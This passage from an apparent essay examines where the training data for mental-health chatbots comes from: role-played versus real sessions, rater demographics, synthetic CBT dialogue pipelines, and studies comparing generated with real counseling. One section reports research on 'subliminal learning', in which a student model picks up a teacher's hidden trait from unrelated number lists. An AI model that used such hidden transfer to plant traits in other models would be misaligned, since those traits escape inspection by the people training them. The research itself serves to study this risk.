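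RealCBT, a set of 76 sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps clients examine and change unhelpful thoughts, is the hardest to classify. In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the sessions "authentic", but these also came from public video sites, and the search terms included "CBT role play" and "CBT case study". The researchers checked each video's views, likes and channel owner to confirm that the sources were credible. These checks may show that a professional led the session, but not that the client really had the problem. The paper doesn't separate role-plays from sessions with actual clients.

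Any real clients were people whose therapy could appear on YouTube, which probably excludes most patients. Of the 76 clients, 64 were female, 69 had a positive attitude toward the session, and two had a negative one. Three language models assigned these labels by majority vote, and the researchers checked 30% of the sessions by hand. The sessions last 16 minutes on average. A model can therefore learn very little from the dataset about men who didn't want to attend, or about how a bad session goes after 40 minutes. The published breakdown also leaves out race and country.

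Researchers don't agree on what to call such data. Gong and colleagues classify ESConv as real and AnnoMI as semi-real, yet RealCBT, which comes from the same kind of website as AnnoMI, has "real" in its name. These labels matter when a study compares "real" therapy with machine-written therapy, because the "real" conversations may come from crowdworkers or people making a teaching video.

### What Therabot learned from each group

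Therabot's early failures show what can happen when a chatbot learns from people who were talking for another purpose. Jacobson said on Depresh Mode that the first version learned from peer-support forums partly because research had found better mental health among cancer survivors with access to such forums. But forums may help people because they meet others in the same position, and a chatbot can't provide that by copying those others' posts.

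Accounts of the second Therabot's training data differ. The Daily Beast's *The Strange Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot* reports that the team used psychotherapy transcripts, which could suggest real patients. Jacobson said on Depresh Mode that the material came from videos made to train therapists. If so, it came from much the same kind of source as AnnoMI.

AnnoMI probably explains why that version kept answering "Mm-hm". In its good examples, a third of the counselors' turns contain no question, information or reflection. When the researchers removed duplicate turns from the whole dataset, this category shrank to 14%, so much of it must be stock phrases that counselors repeat. In a spoken session, "Mm-hmm" encourages the client to go on. A model trained to predict the counselor's next turn will learn to produce it too, even in reply to someone who has typed "What should I do?"

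For the third version, the experts who wrote the dialogues could deliberately depart from ordinary therapy. A psychologist might spend three to six hours on assessment before starting treatment, but users found it unacceptable for a chatbot to keep asking questions without offering anything in return, so Therabot starts working on a problem early. It also asks questions that lead users to examine their own distorted thoughts, which is close to the skill that ESConv leaves out.

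Therabot's training differs most from Asia's work in how to answer a user who says "I love you." Asia was paid to say it back, but Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the team trained Therabot not to, and to ask what makes the user feel that way. Models trained on these two sets of replies would respond to the same lonely person in opposite ways, and neither would have learned its response from a real therapy session.

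The experts' dialogues weren't the only influence on Therabot, either. Michael Heinz told Valley News that the team had trained its own model "from scratch". Jacobson was more specific, telling Hepburn that the versions in the clinical trial were Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available language models that the team fine-tuned on its own data. Those versions would have started with whatever Falcon and Llama 2 had already learned from the internet.

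Jacobson credits the new data for the large rise in good replies. That's plausible, given how differently the versions behaved. But the rise happened between 2019 and mid-2022, when the available language models were also improving quickly, and the team graded the replies itself. A fair test would train the same model on each of the three kinds of data and have outsiders grade the results.

### Does it matter where the raters live?

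The raters' location affects what a model learns from their ratings if people in different places prefer different replies and the developer lets those preferences influence training.

Take an invented example in which raters compare a reply that gives advice with one that asks a question. Raters in one country prefer the advice 70% of the time, and raters in another prefer it 30% of the time. If the first country supplies 80% of the ratings, the advice wins

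0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these ratings would score the advice about 0.49 points higher than the question. If the developer moves work abroad until the first country supplies only 20%, the advice wins 38% of the comparisons and scores 0.49 points lower. Training now favors the question, although no rater has changed their mind.

Raters' backgrounds do affect models, though probably less than this. The models that Ali and colleagues tuned on different groups' ratings differed by only a few percentage points. Those groups differed by gender, race and politics, so it is still unclear how much a rater's country matters, particularly for conversations about mental health.

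Older accounts of who the raters were don't show who rates replies for models in 2026. In 2022, for example, OpenAI reported that about 40 contractors had helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that most of them lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

Instructions also affect whose preferences the ratings reflect. If a developer gives raters a detailed rulebook and drops anyone who departs from it, the ratings mostly reflect the developer's preferences, wherever the raters live. Something similar happened with ESConv's supporters, since more than nine in ten applicants did not pass the tutorial. Looser instructions leave more to the rater's own judgment. A rater told only to pick the "more caring" reply has to decide whether it's caring to suggest that a depressed woman confide in her mother-in-law, and the answer may well depend on where the rater grew up.

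### What companies would have to disclose

Very little is public about where companies have sensitive conversations written, performed or rated. Even the total number of data workers is uncertain. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a World Bank estimate of between 150 and 430 million, which covers far more than work on conversations.

Asking the workers reveals little, because they often don't know what they are helping to build. Du and Okolo describe Kenyan data labelers on a platform called Remotasks who didn't know it belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology firms. Workers who do know something may be unable to share it. Asia had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before he could complete his application, and he hid the nature of the job from his wife.

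He now demands that companies disclose their AI architectures and any hidden connections between chat services, AI companions and dating platforms. Only the connections would show whether he was training AI, because a model's architecture contains no information about who wrote its training data. The chat company would have to say whether it had trained AI on the logs or passed them to anyone who did, and the makers of AI companions would have to list where their conversations came from.

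Disclosing that a company used the logs still wouldn't show whose behavior they contain. A developer would also need to publish, for each side of the conversations, which countries the writers lived in, whether they were speaking as themselves or playing someone, and what instructions they had. Totals would be enough, so the developer wouldn't have to name any worker or customer. Some companies may already hold much of this information. For example, Asia's messages carried a code that distinguished them from those of other workers on the same profile.

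For ratings, the equivalent would be the number of raters in each country and the rulebook they followed. The public datasets need to add much less. ESConv could include the workers' countries if they were recorded, and RealCBT needs a column showing which of its 76 clients were acting.

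## Whose behavior does an AI-generated dialogue contain?

In a synthetic dialogue, a language model writes both the client's and the helper's words, so the text doesn't record anyone's behavior. It does reflect the choices of several people, including whoever wrote the model's instructions and whoever chose the kind of therapy to imitate. It also reflects the model's own tendencies, and it can reflect any real material used to generate it.

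### How CACTUS turns one sentence into a session

CACTUS is a set of 31,577 English dialogues in the style of CBT. In *Cactus*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) give two privacy reasons for making it. Using a commercial chatbot as a counselor means sending clients' messages to another company, so they wanted to train an open model instead. Real sessions would have been the ideal training data, but none were public, mainly because someone might identify the clients.

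One of their examples, a client named Margaret Turner, shows the steps:

1. A crowdworker invented a negative thought for a fictional person: "Many consider me a nerd. I'm such useless social person." The researchers took this from a public dataset called PatternReframe, along with labels for the errors of reasoning in it and a more balanced version of the thought.
2. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 expanded the thought into an intake form. Margaret became a 54-year-old researcher at Google who had felt this way since her teens, and more so since starting her job a week earlier.
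3. GPT-3.5 chose from 12 CBT techniques and wrote a therapy plan. Margaret's was a behavior experiment, in which she would start a conversation with a colleague and see whether it went as badly as she feared.
4. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote the whole session as a script, including both speakers. The researchers told it whether Margaret's attitude was positive, neutral or negative.
5. The researchers dropped scripts with the wrong length or format, which left 35,252. GPT-3.5 then graded these on six items from a scale for rating CBT therapists, and the researchers dropped those that averaged below 5 out of 6. The grading removed about one script in ten.

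They then trained small Llama models on the dialogues and named the result CAMEL. It learned to write a therapy plan and then the counselor's messages, one at a time.

No client or counselor took part in any of these sessions. Psychologists helped choose the techniques and screen the negative thoughts, but they didn't write the replies. The closest thing to a client's own words is the crowdworker's sentence about being a nerd.

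The published examples include all three versions of Margaret, and each ends the session by agreeing to talk to a colleague, though the negative Margaret hesitates more and asks what happens if it makes things worse. GPT-3.5 had put that conversation in the plan as an experiment before Margaret said anything. A model trained on sessions like these has little chance to learn what to do when a client leaves unconvinced.

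Writing both speakers in one script probably adds to this, because the model that writes Margaret's answers also has the counselor's plan. Lee and colleagues tried having two separate models talk to each other, but human raters found the single-model scripts more natural.

### Three other designs

In *Interactive Agents*, Qiu and Lan (2024) used two separate agents to create SimPsyDial, a Chinese dataset. Four professional counselors read posts in which real people had asked for help on a public mental health site. They turned the posts into 1,000 role cards, each with the client's age, family situation, personality, resistance to counseling and main complaint. One copy of GPT-4 played the client from the card. A second copy played the counselor without seeing the card, so it had to ask questions to find out what was wrong.

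In a later paper, *PsyDial*, Qiu and Lan (2025) started from 2,382 real text-based therapy sessions on a Chinese counseling platform. For each session, they searched for public posts that resembled what the client had said. They then deleted all the client's messages and had GPT-4o write new ones based on a post and the counselor's real replies. The result is a semi-real dataset, but a language model also revised the counselors' messages, because the invented client messages didn't always fit them. The counselors' vocabulary shrank from 25,100 different words to 16,421, even though their messages became longer.

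SQPsych, the German project that based its sessions on real clients' questionnaires, began with the records of 2,090 people, some with major depression and some without. Vu and colleagues converted each person's details and scores on depression and anxiety scales into plain sentences. The terms of access required the records to stay in a controlled environment, so the team couldn't send them to OpenAI or any other outside service and ran seven openly available models on its own machines. In each session, one instance of a model played the client and another played the therapist, and both had the client's records.

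| Dataset | Who determined the client's words | Who determined the counselor's words | Who determined the course of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | GPT-4o, using a crowdworker's invented thought and GPT-3.5's intake form | GPT-4o, in the same script | GPT-3.5, through a CBT plan |
| SimPsyDial | GPT-4, using a counselor's role card based on a real post | A second GPT-4 agent | The researchers, through a three-stage prompt and a rule for ending the session |
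| PsyDial | GPT-4o, using a stranger's post and the real counselor's replies | A real counselor, then a language model that revised the replies | Mostly the original client and counselor |
| SQPsych | One of seven open models, using a real person's records | A second instance of the same model, using the same records | The therapist model, following CBT guidance |

PsyDial is the only one in which a real client affected how the session unfolded. The client's words were replaced with strangers' posts, but they determined which posts were used. The counselor was also responding to the client's original words, so the order of topics and the timing of questions still partly reflect the client.

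### Where the behavior comes from

SQPsych shows most clearly how dialogues vary with the model that writes them, because seven models wrote sessions for the same people under the same instructions. Messages averaged 26 tokens with QwQ and 52 with Gemma, and sessions averaged 16 turns with Qwen2.5 and 25 with Llama 3.3. Two psychotherapists scored five sessions from each model, and average scores for therapist skill ranged from 11.3 (QwQ) to 15.3 (Gemma) out of 18. Five sessions per model are too few to rank the models reliably, but the differences in length come from the full datasets.

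Here, a privacy restriction also directly changed whose behavior a model learned. The terms of access ruled out GPT-4o, so models trained on SQPsych learned from dialogues written by Gemma, Mistral and the others instead, although the patients behind the dialogues stayed the same.

GPT models have their own biases. Before building CACTUS, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o 150 negative thoughts and asked it to choose suitable CBT techniques. In almost half the cases, it chose to have the client look for evidence for and against the thought, while psychologists varied their choices more. GPT-3.5, which wrote the plans for CACTUS, had an even stronger bias. In trial conversations, the simulated clients were too cooperative and explained their problems in psychological jargon. Lee and colleagues used the intake forms and the three attitudes to try to correct this.

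Instructions can override some of these habits. SimPsyDial's counselor asks one question at a time because its prompt requires it to, and the prompt also forbids empathy, restating and affirming in the early stage. The client is likewise following instructions when it speaks in one or two sentences and doesn't say thank you too soon, so its reserve isn't evidence of how Chinese clients talk.

But the same prompts show that instructions don't always work as intended. The client's prompt called for 50 rounds of conversation and the counselor's told it not to end the session, yet the sessions averaged 13 turns. The program stopped a session whenever the counselor used one of several closing phrases, including "good luck", "take care" and "keep it up", so a few words of encouragement could end a conversation midway.

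The school of therapy determines what counts as a good reply, and sometimes what the client must do. A CBT therapist looks for errors in a client's thinking, and the thoughts in PatternReframe were errors by design. Margaret's plan is therefore to test whether her colleagues really look down on her, with the expectation that they don't. She is supposed to notice evidence for and against her belief, but the later steps only cover using the results to challenge the belief and replace it with a more balanced one.

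*CATCH* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bases its dialogues on single-session therapy, which tries to leave the client with a workable plan after one meeting. Its outline for the last stage has the client accept the counselor's solutions and agree to try them. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) divides the counselor into five agents, one each for reflecting, asking questions, offering solutions, reassuring the client that their reactions are normal, and explaining psychology. A separate selector picks which agents to use, and a final agent merges their suggestions. This gives the researchers more control over the mix of techniques, but it also limits the counselor to the five they chose.

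The real material behind a session may affect the simulated client less than expected. Vu and colleagues also generated sessions without the questionnaires, using only basic information about each person. For six of the seven models, the psychotherapists, who didn't know which sessions were which, scored the therapist higher when the session used the questionnaires. The client's score hardly changed for most models. However, that score covered concise speech, pauses, simple words and taking part in the ending. It didn't measure whether the simulated client resembled the person who had filled in the questionnaires, so an effect on the client could have gone unnoticed.

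Several datasets also take their client profiles from the same source. MAGneT used CACTUS's profiles, and *PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) returned to PatternReframe for its own. Combining all three datasets would give a developer more varied counseling styles, but the clients' problems would still trace back to the same group of crowdworkers.

### How a smaller model takes on these tendencies

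Developers usually train the smaller model, or student, by imitation. Suppose that in some situation x, the generator gives reply y with probability g(y | x), and the student gives it with probability π(y | x). With enough examples, the student's average loss is

−Σ g(y | x) log π(y | x)

summed over all possible replies. This is smallest when π equals g. A perfect student would therefore reproduce the generator's replies and how often it gives each one.

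Say the generator responds to a certain kind of worry by asking for evidence 60% of the time and by reflecting the client's feelings 40% of the time. The student's loss is lowest when the student uses the two responses in the same proportions. This holds even if a good therapist would ask for evidence only 20% of the time, because no therapist's choices appear in the calculation.

Filtering changes these proportions. If a grader keeps 90% of the dialogues that ask for evidence and 60% of those that reflect feelings, the share asking for evidence rises to

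0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24) = 69%

and the student learns the grader's preference along with the generator's. A developer who then has the chatbot always choose its likeliest reply could turn 69% into 100%.

Models that imitate people also copy things that make no sense for a chatbot. In the SimPsyDial study, Qiu and Lan found that models trained on real counseling sometimes produced people's names or told the client that "our counseling time is up," although a chatbot, unlike the human counselors, has no schedule to keep.

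The student copies the generator's behavior under particular instructions, which may differ from the generator's default behavior. PSY-STEP reports that when GPT-4o was prompted to act as a CBT counselor, 76% of its questions belonged to a single type, labeled "identify". The figure was 28% for CAMEL, which had learned from GPT-4o's scripts. Those scripts followed therapy plans that called for various techniques, and CAMEL seems to have learned that variety. So the instructions can matter more than the generator's default behavior, at least for something as easy to specify as the type of question.

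Some projects also use the generator after this stage. In PSY-STEP, the student wrote ten possible replies at each turn, and GPT-4o scored them for empathy, clarity and keeping to the plan. Training then pushed the student toward the best-scoring replies and away from the worst. GPT-4o also played the client in these conversations, so both the client behavior the student practiced on and the standard for a good reply came from GPT-4o.

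An AI judge can even favor a model trained on generated text over one trained on real text. Qiu and Lan trained one model on PsyDial's original sessions and another on the fully revised version. A GPT-based judge chose the second model's replies 59.5% of the time and the first's 35.9%. Its choices agreed fairly well with those of licensed counselors, so the revised sessions may have been better training data. But the researchers also found that such judges tend to favor long replies, and the revision had made the counselors' messages longer.

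### Can traits pass through unrelated text?

The habits described so far are all visible in the dialogues. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and tested when the trait transfers.

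Researchers instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal, such as wolves, and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. This copy never saw the instruction about wolves. But in one version of the experiment, when they asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training.

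Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when the teacher and the student shared a base model, the model both started from before any further training or instructions. Their explanation is that copies of a base model have the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so a change that makes the student's number lists more like the teacher's also tends to make its other answers more like the teacher's.

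Nief and colleagues found further limits. They used a common method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect varied widely with the size of this set, known as its rank. The share of answers naming wolves was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. The 50.4% came from using Qwen's default instruction in both training and testing, and the figure fell to 12.9% when the test had no instruction. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all, and neither did any preference they tested in Llama 3.1.

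These results don't settle what happens in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them.

This hidden route probably played little part in the four counseling datasets. CACTUS, SimPsyDial and PsyDial used GPT models to write dialogues for student models such as Llama and Qwen. SQPsych's students were all copies of Llama 3 8B, and its seven generators were much larger models with different weights. The students most likely learned from their generators only what a careful reader could find in the text.

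The condition is easier to meet when privacy rules keep data in-house. A hospital that can't send its records out might well use the same open model to write the dialogues and then train it on them. If the hospital told the model to play a dismissive therapist in some of the dialogues, deleting every dismissive reply might not remove the whole effect on the trained model. But Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so we don't know whether a way of treating clients would transfer similarly.

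### The case for generating dialogues

Developers have good reasons to use synthetic dialogues besides the shortage of real ones. They can choose which clients appear and include rare situations without exposing a patient's private information, though each of these benefits depends on an assumption.

Developers can control who appears in generated dialogues only through the features they set. Lee and colleagues set the clients' attitudes in CACTUS, and the three attitudes appeared in 36%, 34% and 30% of the dialogues. GPT-3.5 filled in the ages, and 46% of clients were in their twenties or thirties, 1.8% were teenagers and 0.3% were in their eighties. A developer could request more old people, but the model may produce only stereotypes of how people in their eighties talk about their problems.

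A large and varied dataset can also come from very few people. *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) generated 760 sessions from 76 diagrams of how clients' thoughts, feelings and actions affected each other, such as a fear of judgment that leads to overthinking. The diagrams came from real therapy with six patients. The researchers gave each diagram to several invented clients with different ages and circumstances. This method assumes that the same pattern could occur in all of those clients, and that six patients with anxiety and depression had enough patterns between them.

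For rare situations, the developer has to rely on the generator for good responses. Real data may contain no session with someone who hears threatening voices, while a generator can write hundreds. These dialogues fill a gap in q(x), the mix of people and situations in the training data, but they aren't evidence of how a skilled therapist would respond, which is the other half of each training example. If the generator's own training data contained few good responses to such situations, hundreds of dialogues will mostly repeat the same guess.

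Some projects have avoided the difficult cases. Lee and colleagues excluded delusions and hallucinations from CACTUS because they considered CBT unsuitable for them, and they recommend their model only for mild depression and anxiety. Vu and colleagues left out schizophrenia and bipolar disorder because they had too few records of either. Both decisions are reasonable, but as a result these synthetic datasets lack the same severe cases as the real data.

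How much an AI-generated dialogue protects privacy depends on its source material. The case is simplest for CACTUS, because its clients' problems were invented. SimPsyDial used no therapy records, but one of its published role cards includes a long, detailed first-person account of a 20-year-old's quarrel with her mother. If that account closely follows a post, someone who knew the family might recognize it. For PsyDial, experts compared 500 of the rebuilt sessions with the originals and found that no private information had carried over. This is good evidence, but the check covered about a fifth of the dataset and relied on the experts to notice details that only a client's family or friends might recognize.

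## How do generated counseling sessions differ from real ones?

The main difference is that the two speakers in generated counseling sessions seem to adapt to each other less than people do in real ones. Gong and colleagues found this by comparing ten datasets for process fidelity, which is how closely a conversation unfolds turn by turn like a real one, regardless of how it ends. Generated sessions usually read well, and many end plausibly.

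The researchers used ESConv, the peer-support chats between crowdworkers, as their human standard. They compared it with AnnoMI, PsyDial, CACTUS, SimPsyDial and two newer synthetic datasets, PsychEval and PsyChain. GPT-5 wrote PsychEval's Chinese sessions from published case reports, and several model agents wrote PsyChain's sessions together. The researchers also generated 2,050 chats in the style of a crisis text line. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, labeled the emotion in every message, and the researchers converted the clients' emotions into distress scores from 0 to 1. They sorted the counselors' turns into ESConv's eight kinds of reply, which they call strategies.

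### Endings depend on the instructions

In ESConv, 95.2% of chats start with the client in a negative mood, and 67.3% end with the client in a positive one. In SimPsyDial, 84.2% end positively. In one of the researchers' own conditions, one model played the client and another played the counselor. Only 7.2% of those chats ended positively, and in more than half of them the client's mood never changed.

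The instructions probably explain much of both extremes. SimPsyDial's counselor had to ask the client to summarize their improvements near the end, and its encouraging words could end the session. In the researchers' condition, the client's instructions were to doubt suggestions and stay with painful feelings instead of moving on to solutions. The two models also had trouble ending chats naturally, so chats often continued until the program cut them off.

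A realistic rate of good endings is therefore easy to produce and is weak evidence that the conversations are realistic. If a developer mixed four parts SimPsyDial with one part of these two-agent chats, 69% of the conversations would end positively. That is very close to the rate in ESConv, but the individual conversations would be no more realistic than before.

How a client's distress changes during a session is more informative than how the session ends. In ESConv, the first message with low distress comes 56% of the way through on average, and about half of the client's messages after that also show low distress. Clients also vary a lot. When the researchers grouped all the conversations into five typical courses, such as early relief or distress that never lifts, the most common course covered 30% of ESConv. In the two-agent condition, 93% of the chats followed one course, unresolved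 distress. CACTUS and SimPsyDial were much closer to the human spread, perhaps because they used varied client profiles and planned stages. Generating more sessions with a narrow method adds few new kinds of client.

Generated clients also open up too soon. *CounselTraj* (2026) reports that clients in synthetic sessions tend to give detailed accounts from the start, rarely answer briefly, and cooperate too readily. The sessions are also shorter than those in KokoroChat, a human-collected set of hour-long text sessions that average about 36 turns. PsyDial's sessions are as long as KokoroChat's because they follow real counselors' sessions, but GPT-4o wrote the clients' words, and these clients also disclose early. Training on such clients gives a model few examples of how to draw out someone who gives only short answers.

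### Measuring how the speakers respond

To measure responsiveness, Gong and colleagues took three messages in a row: one from the client, the counselor's reply, and the client's next message. Let Yₜ be the client's current distress (low, medium or high), Xₜ the strategy or emotion in the counselor's reply, and Yₜ₊₁ the client's distress in the next message. The measure is conditional mutual information:

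I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) = Σ p(y, x, y′) log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

The sum runs over every combination of current state y, counselor's turn x and next state y′. The result, in bits, is how much knowing the counselor's turn reduces uncertainty about the client's next state when the current state is already known.

Suppose every client is in high distress, counselors reassure half of them and advise the other half, and half of all clients feel better in their next message. If 50% improve after each kind of reply, knowing the reply doesn't help predict whether a client improves, and the measure is 0 bits. If 60% improve after reassurance and 40% after advice, it is 0.029 bits. If everyone improves after reassurance and nobody does after advice, it is 1 bit.

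In a limited sample, chance patterns push this number up. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the counselors' turns among clients in the same current state, recalculated the measure many times, and subtracted the average. If counselors usually give advice late and clients usually feel better late, advice will also predict relief even when neither speaker is reacting to the other. For the final figures, the researchers removed most of this timing effect by shuffling turns only within the same fifth of the conversation.

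| Dataset | Chats that end positively | Strategy score (bits) | Emotion score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 67.3% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | 27.7% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial | 56.9% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | 78.2% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | 48.0% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| SimPsyDial | 84.2% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | 88.2% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| The researchers' two-agent chats | 7.2% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

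Even ESConv's scores are low. In the simplified example, its strategy score would mean that the client improves about 62% of the time after one reply and 38% after the other. For the two-agent chats, the rates would be about 53% and 47%, so the client's next mood is nearly the same whatever the counselor does.

CACTUS and PsychEval match ESConv on strategy, but Gong and colleagues don't think this shows real adaptation. In each dataset, one model followed a plan and wrote both speakers, so it could write the advice and the client's relief together. PsyDial's high emotion score has a similar problem, because GPT-4o could see the counselor's later messages when it wrote the client's.

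The measure also can't show who is adapting to whom. A supporter may offer advice because the client already sounds calmer in a way that a three-level label is too coarse to record. The advice would then predict a calm next message without having caused it.

Which of the two happens matters for training. If human supporters adjust to the client and generated counselors don't, a model trained by imitation will copy counselors who don't adjust. If the weakness is in the client, it does more harm when a model practices with a simulated user than when it learns by imitation. If the simulated client's mood is the same after a good reply and a bad one, the model has almost nothing to learn from, at least when the training score depends on that mood.

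### What better prompts changed

Gong and colleagues next tested whether they could fix these problems by asking for what was missing. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote 100 chats with the original prompt and 100 with added instructions. One instruction was that the client shouldn't recover just because the conversation was nearing its end. Another was that the client's next emotion should depend on how warm and fitting the counselor's last message was.

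The instructions about recovery helped somewhat. The first low-distress message came 38% of the way through the chat instead of 26%, which closed about 40% of the gap with ESConv. Positive endings rose from 53% to 58%.

Responsiveness changed much less. The emotion score rose from 0.001 to 0.002, compared with 0.019 for ESConv. The strategy score nearly doubled, from 0.007 to 0.013, but is still a third of the human figure.

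The counselor's choice of strategies hardly changed either. With the original prompt, the top two, affirmation and suggestions, made up 79.8% of the counselor's turns. When the researchers asked for more variety, the figure was 78.5%. Human supporters in ESConv vary their replies much more, whether the share of their top two strategies is 34.6%, as the researchers report, or 43.8%, as their own breakdown shows. The lower figure seems to be a slip, because it is almost exactly the combined share of affirmation and suggestions, while the two most common strategies in ESConv are questions and affirmation.

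Newer models had the same weakness. With the original prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol's clients first reached low distress 59% of the way through, close to the 56% in human chats, and 70% of its chats ended positively. But 81% of the improvement came in the last fifth of the chat, compared with about half in ESConv. Its strategy score was only 0.010, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.009 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.011.

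These experiments don't rule out generated clients that respond realistically. The researchers changed only the prompts, and one model always wrote both sides. They didn't train a client model on real people's messages, although such training made the simulated user a better practice partner in Suh and colleagues' writing experiment.

### Is ESConv a fair standard?

ESConv differs from the synthetic data partly because its supporters were peers, who may talk about themselves and make small talk. Gong and colleagues point out that professional norms discourage both. Self-disclosure makes up 11.9% of supporters' turns in ESConv and none in CACTUS, and many therapists would say its absence is appropriate.

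The 67.3% rate of positive endings is also a questionable target, because ESConv's filtering favored chats in which the help-seeker felt better. Gong and colleagues treat gratitude as a low-distress emotion, so a chat would probably count as ending positively if the client wrote "thanks, bye" while still miserable.

A dataset can differ from ESConv even when no language model wrote any of it. People spoke both parts in AnnoMI, yet it also differs significantly from ESConv in how distress changes, how often conversations end positively, how varied they are, and how well the counselor's strategy predicts the client's next state. On that last measure, AnnoMI scores even lower than SimPsyDial.

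The emotion score separates human and generated conversations better, since all eight fully synthetic sets score below AnnoMI. But the margin is small (CACTUS scores 0.009 and AnnoMI 0.011), and the analysis included only 130 AnnoMI conversations. A large set of real professional sessions would resolve much of this uncertainty, but such sessions are scarce, which is why developers generate them and also why the generated ones are hard to check.

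The labels are another weak point. Gong and colleagues checked GPT-5.6 Luna against two other language models on 705 client messages from ESConv. Each pair of models chose the same emotion for 65% to 70% of the messages, and their distress scores were fairly closely correlated (0.81 to 0.85). But the check included no human labels, so it can't detect mistakes that all three models make. Another model translated the messages in the Chinese datasets before they were labeled, which may have changed their emotional tone.

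### Emotional range in CBT sessions

Wang and colleagues, who collected RealCBT, compared its emotions with those in CACTUS using a published word list rather than a language model. The list scores words for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how much in control). They averaged these scores over a ten-word window that moved through each session one word at a time. To make the comparison fairer, they took the 58 RealCBT sessions about the three most common problems, then drew ten samples of CACTUS sessions with the same mix of problems.

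They conclude that real sessions are more emotionally varied, but this is clear only for the counselors. Real counselors varied more in valence (0.147, against 0.129 for generated ones) and in arousal, and both differences held in all ten samples. Generated counselors were also more positive on average. Generated clients tended to vary more in valence than real ones, though the difference was significant in only one sample. Real clients varied slightly more in arousal, and that difference was significant in six.

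In all ten samples, generated clients returned to their usual mood faster than real clients after an emotional moment. Their moods also followed more similar paths. The average correlation in valence was 0.22 between two generated clients and 0.02 between two real ones. This is consistent with generated clients getting upset and recovering on a similar schedule, although 0.22 is still a weak correlation.

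RealCBT's public videos are an imperfect standard for comparison because some of the clients may have been acting, and far fewer of them had a negative attitude than the clients in CACTUS. The word list is also limited because it gives "happy" the same score in "I'm happy" and "I haven't been happy in years."

### Trauma therapy

BN, Mattioli and colleagues (2025) had a better standard of comparison because they used real sessions with patients who had agreed to take part in research. Their paper, *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?*, reports comparing 200 real sessions with 200 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sessions were of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the client recounts the trauma aloud in the present tense, usually for 30 to 45 minutes, and the therapist asks for a distress rating about every five minutes. The researchers can't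 release the real sessions, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

The generated and real sessions had similar average readability scores (89.2 and 88.1), and speakers alternated with almost the same regularity in both. But turns in the real sessions were on average three times as long as in the generated ones and varied far more in length, because clients sometimes talked for a long time without a break.

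The researchers also read generated sessions and marked lapses in the treatment, and a licensed psychotherapist then reviewed those lapses. In one session, the therapist interrupted the client's account to praise a "really powerful insight," which sounds kind but takes the client out of the memory. In others, the therapist took over telling the story, let the client avoid the subject, or asked for distress ratings incorrectly. Fluent text can hide clinical errors like these, but the researchers didn't count them, so we don't know how common they are.

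The paper's statistical evidence on distress is weaker than the researchers suggest. They tested ten features of the treatment and took very low p-values as signs that the generated sessions matched the real ones, but a low p-value indicates that the two sets differ. The sets differed in the coherence of the client's story, in emotional engagement and in how the therapist handled avoidance. The researchers treated the change in distress ratings over a session as a possible failure, but the test found no significant difference there (p = 0.073). The evidence that generated therapists monitor distress badly therefore comes from the examples the researchers marked by hand.

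### Does the difference reach the trained model?

A fair test would train one copy of a model on real sessions and another on the same amount of generated sessions, then have real clients talk to both. None of the studies that compare training data does all of this, and the data they call "real" often does not come from real counseling sessions.

*Hybrid Training Approaches for LLMs* (Zhezherau and Yanockin, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-4o mini: one with no extra training, one trained on more than 300 "real" counseling sessions, and one trained on a mix of 500 "real" and synthetic sessions. Their average empathy scores were 8.48, 7.32 and 8.64, respectively. These scores are weak evidence for mixing, because the "real" sessions were role-plays from a video site, and the mixed version had more training data yet beat the version with no extra training by only 0.16 points. GPT-4o played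 all the clients, and the grades came from a scoring prompt, apparently given to a language model.

The drop after training on role-plays resembles the early Therabot's trouble with training videos, and it suggests that more realistic data won't always produce a better model.

*MentalChat16K* (2025) compares versions of seven base models trained on interview data, on dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, or on both. When GPT-4 graded the results, the version trained only on synthetic data came first for six of the seven models. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 favors the style of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model from the same family. Human raters often preferred the synthetic version too, but in several cases they also rated the others well. Combining the two kinds of data didn't consistently help.

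Therapists graded one comparison themselves. Vu and colleagues took Llama 3 8B trained on their synthetic SQPsych sessions and compared it with three other models:

- CAMEL, which learned from CACTUS;
- the same Llama model trained on Psych8k, a set of real counseling exchanges that GPT-4 had rewritten;
- the same Llama model without any counseling training.

The therapists, who didn't know which model had written which reply, preferred the SQPsych model to all three, though they often called it a tie with the Psych8k model. But on a multiple-choice counseling exam, the untrained Llama did better than every model trained on SQPsych when none of them wrote out their reasoning first.

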